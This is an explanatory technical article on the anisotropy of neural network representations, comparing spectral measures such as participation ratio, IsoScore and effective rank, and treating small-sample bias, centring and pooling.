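# Anisotropy of neural network representations: how it is measured and why it matters for generalisation

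## What does it mean for a representation to be anisotropic?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the input's representation. A representation is anisotropic when, over many inputs, the numbers vary much more along some directions than along others. The word comes from the physical sciences, where wood is anisotropic because its strength depends on the direction of the grain. Engineers often train one encoder at great expense, leave it unchanged, and fit a small model on its output for each new task. Researchers disagree about whether these small models work better when the output varies evenly, partly because people use "anisotropy" for several different properties of the numbers.

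### Features, covariance and spectrum

An encoder turns each input into d numbers, called features. In the smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, two language models used in much of the early work, d is 768. Each input is then a point in a space with d axes, and a dataset is a cloud of points.

The mean m is the average of all the feature vectors, and subtracting it from every vector gives the centred features. The covariance Σ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average, over the dataset, of centred feature j times centred feature k. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The formal definition in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also requires more inputs than features. With fewer inputs, some directions would show no variance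 simply because there are too few points.

For a direction v, meaning a vector of length 1, the variance of the centred points' positions along v is vᵀΣv. The first principal direction is a direction that makes this variance as large as possible. Each later one has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are d in total. These directions are eigenvectors of Σ, and the variance along the i-th direction v_i is its eigenvalue μ_i, so Σv_i = μ_i v_i. Positions along two different principal directions are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the features. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

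*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines a distribution as isotropic when its covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all the eigenvalues are equal. A solid ball of points in three dimensions is isotropic, but a flat disk is not, because one of its eigenvalues is zero. A line is as anisotropic as a cloud of points can be. Comparing the variances of individual features can miss anisotropy. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. Their variances are equal, but the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the points form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal.

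Trained networks usually have very uneven spectra. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), researchers have reported power-law spectra, in which the k-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as a fixed power of k, in a wide range of neural systems.

### The linear readout

To use an encoder for a new task, an engineer freezes its parameters so that they no longer change, and collects n inputs with known answers y. The answer might be a price, or 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. A linear readout, also called a linear probe, predicts y as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Ethayarajh (2019) notes in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that linear models on frozen language-model features identify parts of speech almost as well as the best systems of the time.

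Least squares picks the weights w that make the average squared gap between prediction and answer as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights. With Z for the n × d table of centred features and y for the centred answers, it minimises

(1/n)‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the minimum has a closed form:

ŵ = (S + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy/n

Here S = ZᵀZ/n is the covariance of the training sample, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives least squares, provided S has an inverse. The term Zᵀy/n measures how strongly each feature varies with the answer, and the inverse (S + λI)⁻¹ corrects for how much the features spread and overlap. Along a principal direction of the sample, that correction is a division by μ_i + λ, where μ_i is now the sample's eigenvalue. The spectrum affects the readout through this division, because a small eigenvalue gives a small divisor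 unless λ makes it larger.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) and *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) add up the squared gaps without dividing by n, so their λ is n times the one above. Batra and colleagues set λ to 0.001, which for 512 examples is about 0.000002 on the per-sample scale. A penalty that small has little effect unless some eigenvalues are tiny.

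A readout generalises if it does well on cases that weren't used to fit it. The basic measure is prediction error, the expected squared error on new inputs from the same source. One can also measure how much the readout depends on the training sample. A second team that gathers its own n examples of the same task will get different weights, and one can ask how far the two readouts disagree. Balestriero and LeCun illustrate this by drawing 100 training points for a two-class problem many times, fitting a classifier to each draw, and seeing how much the boundary moves. An encoder may also have to generalise to new tasks. Whoever trains it seldom knows what tasks others will use it for, so a claim that one encoder is better "across tasks" needs either a worst case or an assumption about which tasks are likely, called a task prior.

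### Three things people call anisotropy

In research on language models, "anisotropy" first became popular as a term for high cosine similarity between the vectors of unrelated words. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ethayarajh measured it between randomly chosen words in three language models. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last, where unrelated words pointed in nearly the same direction. Such vectors are often said to occupy a "narrow cone". *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers at first considered this a defect because it makes similarity a poor measure of meaning, which harms search and sentence matching.

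Points can lie in a narrow cone, however, only because their mean is far from the origin. If two uncorrelated features each have variance 1, moving the whole cloud of points ten units along the first axis raises the average cosine between random points from 0 to about 0.99 but leaves the covariance unchanged. Real models do have large means. In GPT-2, the entries of the mean vector range from −32.36 to 198.19. Rudman and colleagues also show the converse, that average cosine can miss unequal variances. They use three clouds centred on the origin, with variances of 1 and 1, 3 and 1, and 75 and 1, and all three score as perfectly isotropic by average cosine.

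An analyst who forgets to subtract the mean can also mistake it for an uneven spectrum. For the round cloud moved ten units, the uncentred calculation gives eigenvalues of 101 and 1, while the true eigenvalues are 1 and 1. The same confusion affects attempts to reduce anisotropy. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) trained three BERT-type models with a penalty on high average cosine. The penalty shifted the mean, but the last layers still scored between 0.004 and 0.007 on a scale where 0 means that one direction holds all the variance and 1 means that all eigenvalues are equal.

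Other researchers use the word for a few coordinates with very large values. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine into the contributions of single coordinates and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated it in every contextual model they tried. The most extreme case was XLNet, where one coordinate in the final layer averaged 180.0 and the other 767 averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they deleted one coordinate from that layer, similarities computed from the rest explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions, but they may still serve a purpose. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier coordinates in the last layer of many newer models to the models' tendency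 to predict frequent words.

If a coordinate has unusually large values that are nearly constant across inputs, it shifts the mean but has little effect on the covariance spectrum. If its values vary widely, it lies along or close to a principal direction with a very large eigenvalue. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports the second case. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activations reach about 8,000, and in models of this sort one or two principal directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model of similar size, activations peak at 30 to 40, and hundreds of directions are needed to account for a similar share.

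The remaining sense is the one defined above, an uneven spectrum after centring, and from here on "anisotropy" without qualification means this. It is the right sense for studying readouts for two reasons. First, the constant in a linear readout absorbs any common mean, so a narrow cone that comes only from the mean does not harm a least-squares or ridge readout. Second, rotating the axes of the feature space leaves ridge predictions unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the variance lies in one coordinate or is spread over all 768. The readout's performance depends on the spectrum and on how the target aligns with the principal directions.

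Current work still conflates these senses of anisotropy. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which deals with tests for social bias in word vectors, measures anisotropy by the mean cosine but corrects it by whitening, a linear map that turns the covariance into the identity. The mean cosine ranges from 0.821 to 0.997 for models whose word vectors depend on context. Whitening does more than standardising, which only rescales each coordinate to variance 1. The two features with covariance 0.8 are already standardised, but their covariance matrix still has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2.

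### Two encoders with two features

Two hypothetical encoders make the later arguments easier to check by hand. Each returns two uncorrelated features with mean zero. In the even encoder, both features have variance 1, so the covariance eigenvalues are (1, 1). In the uneven encoder, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, so the eigenvalues are (1.9, 0.1). The total variance is 2 in both.

When plotted, the even encoder's points form a round cloud. If the features are Gaussian, a circle of radius 2.4 around the origin contains 95% of the points. The corresponding ellipse for the uneven encoder extends 3.4 units to the left and right but only 0.8 up and down, because that encoder's first feature holds 95% of the variance.

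The even and uneven encoders can carry exactly the same information. Multiplying the even encoder's first feature by 1.38 and its second by 0.32 gives the uneven encoder, and dividing by the same numbers reverses the change. A linear readout can therefore make the same predictions from either encoder, but with different weights. For example, a weight of 1 on the even encoder's second feature is equivalent to a weight of about 3.2 on the uneven encoder's second feature.

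Balestriero and LeCun compare encoders whose features have the same span and total variance but different covariance eigenvalues. Holding the total variance fixed matters because a given penalty λ has less effect on an encoder with larger features. Otherwise, the comparison would mix up the scale of the feature distribution with its shape.

Suppose the inputs are photographs of animals, the first feature tracks body size, and the second tracks ear shape. Predicting weight then requires the long axis of the ellipse, while telling two breeds apart by their ears requires the short one.

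### The dispute

Balestriero and LeCun recommend equal eigenvalues, arguing that nobody knows in advance which direction a task will need. They prove that for any uneven spectrum there is some task on which ridge regression has a larger bias than it would with an even spectrum of the same total variance. They also prove that without a penalty the fitted weights vary least when the eigenvalues are equal. Batra and colleagues also favour even spectra when choosing which layers of an encoder to read from. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the bias argument holds only for the worst case over all tasks, and that natural tasks have structure. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization*, formalise that objection for simple linear networks, where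 data with an uneven spectrum improve performance to the extent that the dominant direction lines up with the task.

Experiments give mixed results on whether anisotropy helps. Rudman and Eickhoff made three language models less isotropic while adapting them to nine tasks and improved most of the results, usually by a point or less. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, allowed the spectrum to become uneven during training while keeping the total variance fixed. Their system planned more successfully in all four test environments, although it planned using distances between feature vectors and had no linear readout. By contrast, Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 image classifiers and found that those with variance spread over more dimensions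 tended to be more accurate (partial correlation 0.75, controlling for model size).

Das and Chaudhari's main experiment supports uneven spectra less than their paper's title suggests. They found that encoders trained by LeJEPA, a method that aims for an isotropic Gaussian distribution, are far from isotropic, and they improved accuracy on the ImageNet image collection by loosening the target. But the looser target drops only the requirement that a vector's length be independent of its direction. An encoder that met the looser target exactly would still have nearly equal eigenvalues, each within 2/√d of 1, where d is the number of features. For the 256 features they often use, that is within 0.125.

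## How is anisotropy measured?

An encoder with 768 features has 768 eigenvalues, but people who compare encoders usually want one number. They can choose from about ten summaries, which often disagree because some depend on the mean of the features and because they weight large and small eigenvalues differently. These differences are easy to check by hand for four features with eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1).

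### Average cosine similarity

This measure is the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly drawn pairs of inputs. With many representations, it is approximately the squared length of their mean after each is rescaled to length 1. It is high when the representations share a common direction and near zero when they cancel out.

It therefore responds to the mean but does not detect uneven eigenvalues. Centred Gaussian features with eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1) score 0, just as isotropic ones do.

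Published values also follow two conventions. Some are the average cosine itself, but Rudman and colleagues report 1 minus its absolute value, so their high scores mean low cosines. They found lower cosines than earlier studies and suspect sampling noise, since they drew 250,000 pairs and some earlier researchers drew only 1,000. Noise can't explain much of the gap. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Any larger difference must have another cause, such as the choice of text or tokens. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) still uses 1,000 pairs per layer, which is enough for this purpose, and also reports IsoScore (defined below) to measure how evenly variance is spread.

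### The partition-function ratio

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, wanted a measure of how evenly word vectors v(w) spread around the origin. For a unit vector c, they add up

Z(c) = Σ_w exp(c·v(w))

over the vocabulary, and they define isotropy as the smallest value of Z over all directions c divided by the largest. A score of 1 means that Z is the same in every direction.

In a series expansion, the score depends to first order only on the length of the mean vector, and to second order also on the smallest and largest singular values of the matrix of word vectors. To second order, a score of 1 therefore requires a zero mean and equal singular values. The approximation is very coarse, as Mu and Viswanath note. For the GloVe word vectors, whose mean has length 3.15, the first-order formula gives a negative number.

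For Gaussian features with mean m and covariance Σ, the average of exp(c·x) is exactly exp(c·m + cᵀΣc/2). With a zero mean, the score is exp((μ_min − μ_max)/2), which is exp(−1.5) = 0.22 for eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1). Dividing every feature by 10 divides the eigenvalues by 100 and raises the score to 0.985, although the shape of the cloud is unchanged. The score therefore depends on scale as well as shape. In Mu and Viswanath's results, GloVe scores 0.065 and word2vec, another set of word vectors, scores 0.7, but the GloVe vectors are also about four times as long on average (8.30 against 2.04). After Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean and removed the top two or three principal directions, the scores rose to 0.6 and 0.95 respectively.

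Searching every direction c is infeasible, so Z is evaluated only at the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where V is the table of word vectors. *SemPA* (2026), which applies the score to sentence embeddings, similarly uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. This approximation can be very inaccurate when the mean is large. For the round two-feature cloud moved ten units from the origin, the exact ratio is e⁻²⁰, but the approximation gives e⁻¹⁰.

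Rotating the data does not change the shortcut's answer, although Rudman and colleagues also object that it does. The eigenvectors turn with the data, so for a cloud whose two features have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the Gaussian formula gives exp(−0.8) = 0.449 at every angle. They report 0.445 for this cloud, then 0.673 and 0.669 after rotations of 120 and 240 degrees. The last two values match the 0.670 that results from reading the matrix of eigenvectors by rows when it is stored by columns, so a coding error is the likely cause. Their objections about the mean and the scale still hold.

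### Smallest over largest eigenvalue

The simplest measure of the spectrum itself is μ_min/μ_max. It runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling all the features together does not change it. For the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1), it is 0.25. Its reciprocal, here 4, is the condition number, which engineers use to judge how much a matrix inversion can magnify errors.

Neither number depends on the eigenvalues between the two extremes. If 767 of 768 eigenvalues are 1 and the last is 0.001, the condition number is 1,000, even though the variance is equal in all but one direction. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 1, the condition number is only 100, yet a single direction holds 12% of the variance. The smallest eigenvalue matters most for least squares without a penalty, because the fit divides by it.

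Other measures use only the top of the spectrum, such as the share of variance in the largest principal direction, which is 0.5 for (4, 2, 1, 1). Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses a variant, the share held by the single coordinate with the largest variance. Over 19 text encoders, this share predicted how far other similarity measures would beat cosine at matching sentences (rank correlation 0.86). The variant depends on the choice of axes. For the uneven encoder with eigenvalues (1.9, 0.1), the share is 0.95, but rotating the features by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.5. This dependence is appropriate for Parupudi's question because the measures that beat cosine, such as those based on ranking the coordinates, also depend on the axes. It makes the variant unsuitable for ridge readouts, whose predictions don't change when the features are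 rotated.

### The participation ratio, the isotropy ratio and IsoScore

Three popular measures use the whole spectrum, and they turn out to be one quantity. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σμ_i)² / Σμ_i²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is k, so it is a soft count of the directions in use. It ranges from 1 to d. For eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1), it is 64/22 = 2.91. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that people prefer PR to the rank of the covariance matrix because one extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR. They also cite a finding that the top PR directions typically account for 70 to 80% of the variance.

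Batra and colleagues use the isotropy ratio, which is the mean eigenvalue over the root of the eigenvalues' variance plus a small constant δ:

R = μ̄ / √(s² + δ)

Here μ̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the eigenvalues. For eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1), the mean is 2 and the variance is 1.5, so the ratio is 1.63 when δ = 0.

To connect the two, write the sums in PR in terms of μ̄ and s². The eigenvalues add up to dμ̄ and their squares add up to d(μ̄² + s²), so

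PR = dμ̄² / (μ̄² + s²)

d − PR = ds² / (μ̄² + s²)

Dividing the first line by the second gives PR/(d − PR) = μ̄²/s², and the right-hand side equals R² when δ = 0. In the example, 2.91/1.09 ≈ 2.67 ≈ 1.63².

IsoScore takes longer to define. Rudman and colleagues compute it in these steps:

1. Rotate the data onto its principal directions and list the variances μ = (μ_1, …, μ_d).
2. Rescale this list so that its length as a vector is √d, the length of the list (1, …, 1). Call the result μ̂.
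3. Measure the distance from μ̂ to (1, …, 1) and divide by √(2(d − √d)), the largest distance possible. This is the isotropy defect D, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Convert the defect to a number of dimensions in use, k = (d − D²(d − √d))²/d.
5. Rescale k to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

For (4, 2, 1, 1), the rescaled list is (1.71, 0.85, 0.43, 0.43), the defect is 0.54, k is 2.91 and IsoScore is 0.64.

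That k equals PR is no accident. Both μ̂ and (1, …, 1) have squared length d, so the squared distance between them is 2d − 2Σμ̂_i. Step 3 then makes D²(d − √d) equal to d − Σμ̂_i, and the bracket in step 4 collapses to Σμ̂_i. By step 2, Σμ̂_i is √d times Σμ_i divided by the length of μ, which is √(d·PR). Squaring and dividing by d leaves k = PR. Therefore

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

For a test spectrum of (10, 6, 4, 4) followed by 764 ones, the formula gives 0.867, which agrees with the 0.86 that Rudman and Eickhoff report.

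Since the three measures carry the same information, they always rank encoders with the same d in the same order, and a paper that reports all three has not confirmed a result three times. They differ in how they stretch the scale. With 768 features, these are the equivalent values:

| Participation ratio | IsoScore | Isotropy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 384 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
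| 700 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 760 | 0.99 | 9.7 |

The last layers of BERT-type models that scored 0.004 to 0.007 on Rudman and Eickhoff's scale thus have a participation ratio (PR) of about 4 to 6. When d differs, IsoScore and PR can disagree because only IsoScore penalises unused dimensions. For example, a PR of 20 gives an IsoScore of 0.025 with 768 features and 0.005 with 4,096.

The isotropy ratio R exceeds 1 when PR is more than half of d, and it grows without bound as the eigenvalues become equal. This matters when R is used in a formula as if it were a score out of 1. For example, Batra and colleagues choose layers using a score that includes a multiple of 1 − R. That term becomes negative when a layer's PR exceeds half of d, and it has no lower limit.

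The constant δ prevents division by zero, but it makes the ratio depend on the scale of the features. If we multiply all features by s, the eigenvalues grow by s² and the ratio becomes μ̄/√(s²_eig + δ/s⁴), where s²_eig is the original variance of the eigenvalues. The constant therefore matters more as the features get smaller. Many text encoders return vectors of length 1, and with 768 features their mean eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/768, or 0.0013. A perfectly isotropic encoder of this kind scores 1.3 if δ is 10⁻⁶ and 13 if δ is 10⁻⁸. A less isotropic layer with larger features could score higher than either.

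All three measures can miss variance spread thinly across many directions, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the sum of squares. If one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, PR is 4.0. PR is also 4 when just four directions share all the variance equally. A readout could use hundreds of directions in the first case but only four in the second.

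### Effective rank from entropy

An alternative soft count comes from information theory. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares p_i that add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The sum is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when all are equal. Like PR, the effective rank runs from 1 to d and equals k when k directions share the variance evenly. For (4, 2, 1, 1) it is 3.36. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a reassessment of the claim that language models all give similar answers, computes both counts and notes that entropy is more sensitive to the tail of small eigenvalues. The two encoders with a participation ratio of 4 therefore have very different effective ranks, 4 for the one with four active directions and 55 for the one whose remaining variance is spread over 767.

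The best-known version is *RankMe*, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed for comparing image encoders trained without labels. It uses the singular values of the feature table in place of the eigenvalues of the covariance. For centred features, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so large directions count for less and the result is higher. For eigenvalues (4, 2, 1, 1), RankMe gives 3.83, compared with 3.36 when the eigenvalues are used directly. It also adds a tiny constant to each share, which has little effect.

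Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the output of a projector, an extra network attached to the encoder during training and discarded afterwards. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) computes it on the encoder's own output. These outputs are different sets of points, so their RankMe values can differ. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing RankMe only between runs of the same training method, because rank isn't the only thing that affects performance.

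*LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal encoders, reports two entropy-based ranks: RankMe on the raw, uncentred features, and an eigenvalue-based effective rank after centring the features and rescaling every coordinate to variance 1. Rescaling can change the effective rank substantially, depending on how the network orients its features. Our uneven encoder, with uncorrelated features of variance 1.9 and 0.1, has an effective rank of 1.22, which rescaling raises to 2, the maximum. If its features are first rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates already have variance 1, so rescaling does nothing and the effective rank stays at 1.22.

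The name IsoScore can refer to different measures. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) introduces IsoScore as a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly even, but then defines it as the KL divergence of the variance shares from uniform shares. That divergence is log d minus the entropy of the shares, so it is 0 for an even spectrum and rises to log d when one direction holds all the variance. It is a rescaled effective rank that runs in the opposite direction to the original IsoScore.

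### The decay exponent

When the k-th largest eigenvalue μ_k falls roughly as k^(−α), a plot of log μ_k against log k is roughly a straight line with slope −α. The spectrum is nearly flat for small α and decays faster as α grows. For 768 features whose eigenvalues follow the power law exactly, the participation ratio is about 400 for α = 0.5, 32 for α = 1 and 5 for α = 1.5.

The exponent describes the whole spectrum well if the line is straight, but real spectra often bend. *A Comparative Study* warns that the slope can be sensitive to which eigenvalues one fits. For our four-number spectrum, a least-squares line gives α = 1.08 through all four points, 1.23 through the first three, and 1.00 through the first two. A spectrum with a few very large eigenvalues followed by a plateau has no single exponent. Garrido and colleagues similarly object that α-ReQ, a method that ranks encoders by α,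 relies on assumptions that fail when features undergo dimensional collapse, meaning that they occupy a subspace of dimension much smaller than d.

The table collects the measures that depend on the spectrum, with p_i for the variance shares.

| Measure | Formula | All variance in one direction | Isotropic | (4, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition-function ratio (centred Gaussian) | exp((μ_min − μ_max)/2) | depends on scale | 1 | 0.22 |
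| Smallest over largest | μ_min/μ_max | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Condition number | μ_max/μ_min | infinite | 1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | (Σμ_i)²/Σμ_i² | 1 | d | 2.91 |
| IsoScore | (PR − 1)/(d − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Isotropy ratio (δ = 0) | √(PR/(d − PR)) | 1/√(d − 1) | infinite | 1.63 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σp_i log p_i) | 1 | d | 3.36 |
| RankMe (centred features) | the same, with shares of √μ_i | 1 | d | 3.83 |
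| Decay exponent α | minus the slope of log μ_k on log k | undefined | 0 | 1.08 |

None of these formulas includes the target that a readout must predict, so two encoders can have identical spectra even if one puts the useful information in its highest-variance directions and the other in its lowest. *A Comparative Study* suggests that effective rank is reliable for spotting collapse but falls short as a measure of quality, because it counts every high-variance direction whether or not it helps to separate classes. Estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbouring points to find the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and they miss differences in variance between directions. Rudman and colleagues found that such an estimate was 2.0 for all three of their two-feature clouds, even the one with variances of 75 and 1.

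### Why small samples look anisotropic

Everything so far assumes that we know the true covariance. In practice we estimate it from N inputs, and the estimated spectrum is more uneven than the true one. By chance, a finite sample spreads further in some directions than in others, and the leading principal directions are the ones where the sample spreads furthest. The effect is extreme when there are fewer inputs than features. N centred points span at most N − 1 directions, so with 64 inputs and 768 features at least 705 sample eigenvalues are zero.

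For the participation ratio, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let x_1, …, x_N be the feature vectors, with a known mean of zero for simplicity, and let S be the sample covariance. The sum of its squared eigenvalues is

Σμ_i² = (1/N²) Σ_ij (x_i·x_j)²

where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of points, including each point paired with itself. A pair of different points contributes, on average, the true sum of squared eigenvalues. A point paired with itself contributes its length to the fourth power, which is roughly the square of the total variance and much larger. These N self-pairs inflate the denominator of PR. Dividing through by the squared total variance gives

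1/PR_sample ≈ 1/N + 1/PR

Chun and colleagues derive a version with an extra term, 1/Q, for neuroscientists who record only Q of a brain's neurons. Researchers measuring a neural network can read all of its features, so they don't need that term.

For isotropic data PR = d, and the formula becomes PR_sample ≈ dN/(d + N). With d = 768 dimensions and N = 64 samples, PR_sample is about 59, so an isotropic encoder appears to use only 8% of its dimensions. Its sample IsoScore is 0.076, and its sample isotropy ratio is about √(N/d) = 0.29, although the true ratio is infinite.

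Statisticians had found the same effect when testing whether data are isotropic, which they call sphericity. John's test uses the squared coefficient of variation of the sample eigenvalues, U, which is 1/R² with δ = 0. Wang and Yao (2013), in *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations*, prove that for isotropic Gaussian data with many features, NU − d is approximately normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Hence U is about (d + 1)/N, which is 12.0 in our example, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The participation ratio is then d/(1 + U) = 59.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The error is therefore almost the same in every sample, and averaging over repeated small samples does not reduce it. The result also holds for non-Gaussian features that are independent and have finite fourth moments, except that the mean may no longer be 1.

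The bias also makes encoders look more alike. With 64 inputs, an encoder whose true participation ratio is 300 has a measured value of about 53, close to the 59 measured for an isotropic encoder. An encoder whose true value is 10 measures about 8.6. The relative error is small whenever the sample size is much larger than the true participation ratio, so a few thousand tokens are enough for a strongly anisotropic layer. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* samples 5,000 tokens per layer. For a model with 4,096 features, this sample size would reduce a true participation ratio of 50 to a measured 49.5, but it would give an isotropic layer an IsoScore of only 0.55.

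Estimating the smallest eigenvalue accurately takes far more data, because the accuracy depends on the ratio of inputs N to features d. For isotropic data with ten inputs per feature, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value, according to random matrix theory, so the ratio of smallest to largest is 0.27 instead of 1. With a hundred inputs per feature, the ratio is still 0.67.

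Estimates of effective rank from N samples are also too low. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026), a study of classification from few labelled examples, shows that the leading error shrinks in proportion to 1/N but also depends on the full spectrum. Two encoders with the same true effective rank can therefore need different corrections. For r equal eigenvalues and complex Gaussian samples, the underestimate is (r² − 1)/2N, which is r + 1 times what an earlier published formula gives. The participation ratio's error for the same spectrum is about twice as large.

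### Correcting the bias

The calculation above suggests leaving out the self-pairs. Chun and colleagues average only over distinct inputs (and, for brain recordings, distinct neurons) in both the numerator and the denominator of PR. Each average is then unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

On data with a known participation ratio of 50, the corrected estimator recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes. A second test used Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 features per layer, and its last-token representations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate of participation ratio was much too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle of the network and fell again after it. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between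 layers.

IsoScore*, from Rudman and Eickhoff, takes another route. They wanted a measure that works on the small batches of data used in training, so that they could penalise or reward isotropy at each step. They mix the covariance of the batch, Σ_X, with the covariance Σ_S of a much larger sample:

Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ)Σ_X + ζΣ_S

and then apply the last steps of IsoScore to the eigenvalues of Σ_ζ. Statisticians call this shrinkage. At ζ = 0 the result is ordinary IsoScore, and at ζ = 1 the batch plays no part. (One passage of their paper prints the two weights the other way round, but their algorithm and experiments use this version.)

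Their test case was the 768-feature Gaussian with variances (10, 6, 4, 4, 1, …, 1) and a true score of 0.86. Without shrinkage, the scores computed from batches not much larger than d were far too low. With shrinkage, using Σ_S estimated from 75,000 separate points, they report a drastic improvement even with batches of 700.

The size of the improvement depends on ζ. The pair-counting argument also applies to the mixture. Shrinkage multiplies the 1/N term by (1 − ζ)² and adds ζ²/M, where M is the size of the large sample. For a batch of 700, the predicted score is 0.44 without shrinkage, 0.54 at ζ = 0.2 and 0.83 at ζ = 0.8. A small ζ therefore leaves most of the bias when the features are close to isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff use ζ = 0.2 for the values they report on language models, but the bias is slight there because those models have such low participation ratios.

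IsoScore* offers little for a frozen encoder, because anyone with 75,000 inputs for estimating Σ_S can compute the score from them directly. Shrinkage is useful during training, when the encoder keeps changing and each step needs a gradient from the current batch. Rudman and Eickhoff note that the usual fallback when no large sample exists is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ_X. This raises all eigenvalues equally and pushes the score towards isotropy, however anisotropic the representations are.

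### Centring and pooling

Subtracting the mean before applying a formula can change the result more than the choice of formula does. Consider 768 isotropic features with variance 1 and a mean vector whose squared length is 768, the same as the total variance. The participation ratio is 768 with centring but about 4 without it, because the mean adds 768 to one eigenvalue. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its data for this reason and reports that the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum. *LAYERSCOPE* implements RankMe without centring, so its scores can be low merely because the mean is large. For example, a round two-feature cloud with variance 1 in each feature and a mean ten units from the origin has a RankMe of 1.35 without centring and 2 with it.

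The spectrum also depends on which mean is subtracted. If the data fall into groups, such as classes or languages, subtracting each group's own mean removes the differences between groups from the spectrum, while subtracting one overall mean keeps them. The overall mean is the right one for a readout with a single constant. Chun and colleagues distinguish both from a third operation, which subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. This leaves the common mean in place, apart from its component along (1, 1, …, 1), and generally gives a different dimensionality.

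The other choice is pooling, which turns a language model's token vectors (one per word or piece of a word) into a single vector for the sentence. Engineers commonly average the token vectors or keep only the last one. Suppose the variance along each direction is the sum of a part B, from variation shared by all tokens in a sentence, and a part W, from variation that is independent across tokens. Individual tokens then have variance B + W, and the average of T tokens has variance B + W/T, so averaging shrinks the variance along directions in which the tokens of a sentence differ.

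Averaging the token vectors in each sentence can make the variance spectrum more or less uneven, because it shrinks the variance within sentences (W) but not the variance between them (B). Suppose each sentence has 20 tokens and averaging divides W by 20. If one direction has B = 1 and W = 0 and another has B = 0.1 and W = 0.9, the token vectors are isotropic, with variance 1 in both directions, but the sentence averages have variances of 1 and 0.145 and a participation ratio of 1.28. If instead one direction has B = 0.5 and W = 10 and the other has B = 1 and W = 0, the token variances are very uneven (10.5 and 1), but the averages are isotropic. Keeping only the last token of each sentence avoids the shrinking, but last tokens are often punctuation marks, and their variances may differ from those of tokens in general.

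Published studies differ in which representations they measure. Rudman and colleagues use individual tokens, Chun and colleagues use last tokens, and Parupudi uses averages for some encoders and last tokens for others. Parupudi rules out pooling as the explanation for which encoders are anisotropic, because encoders with the same pooling have spectra that range from very even to very uneven. But the comparison uses only one kind of pooling for each encoder, so it doesn't show how much an encoder's spectrum would change if the pooling were switched.

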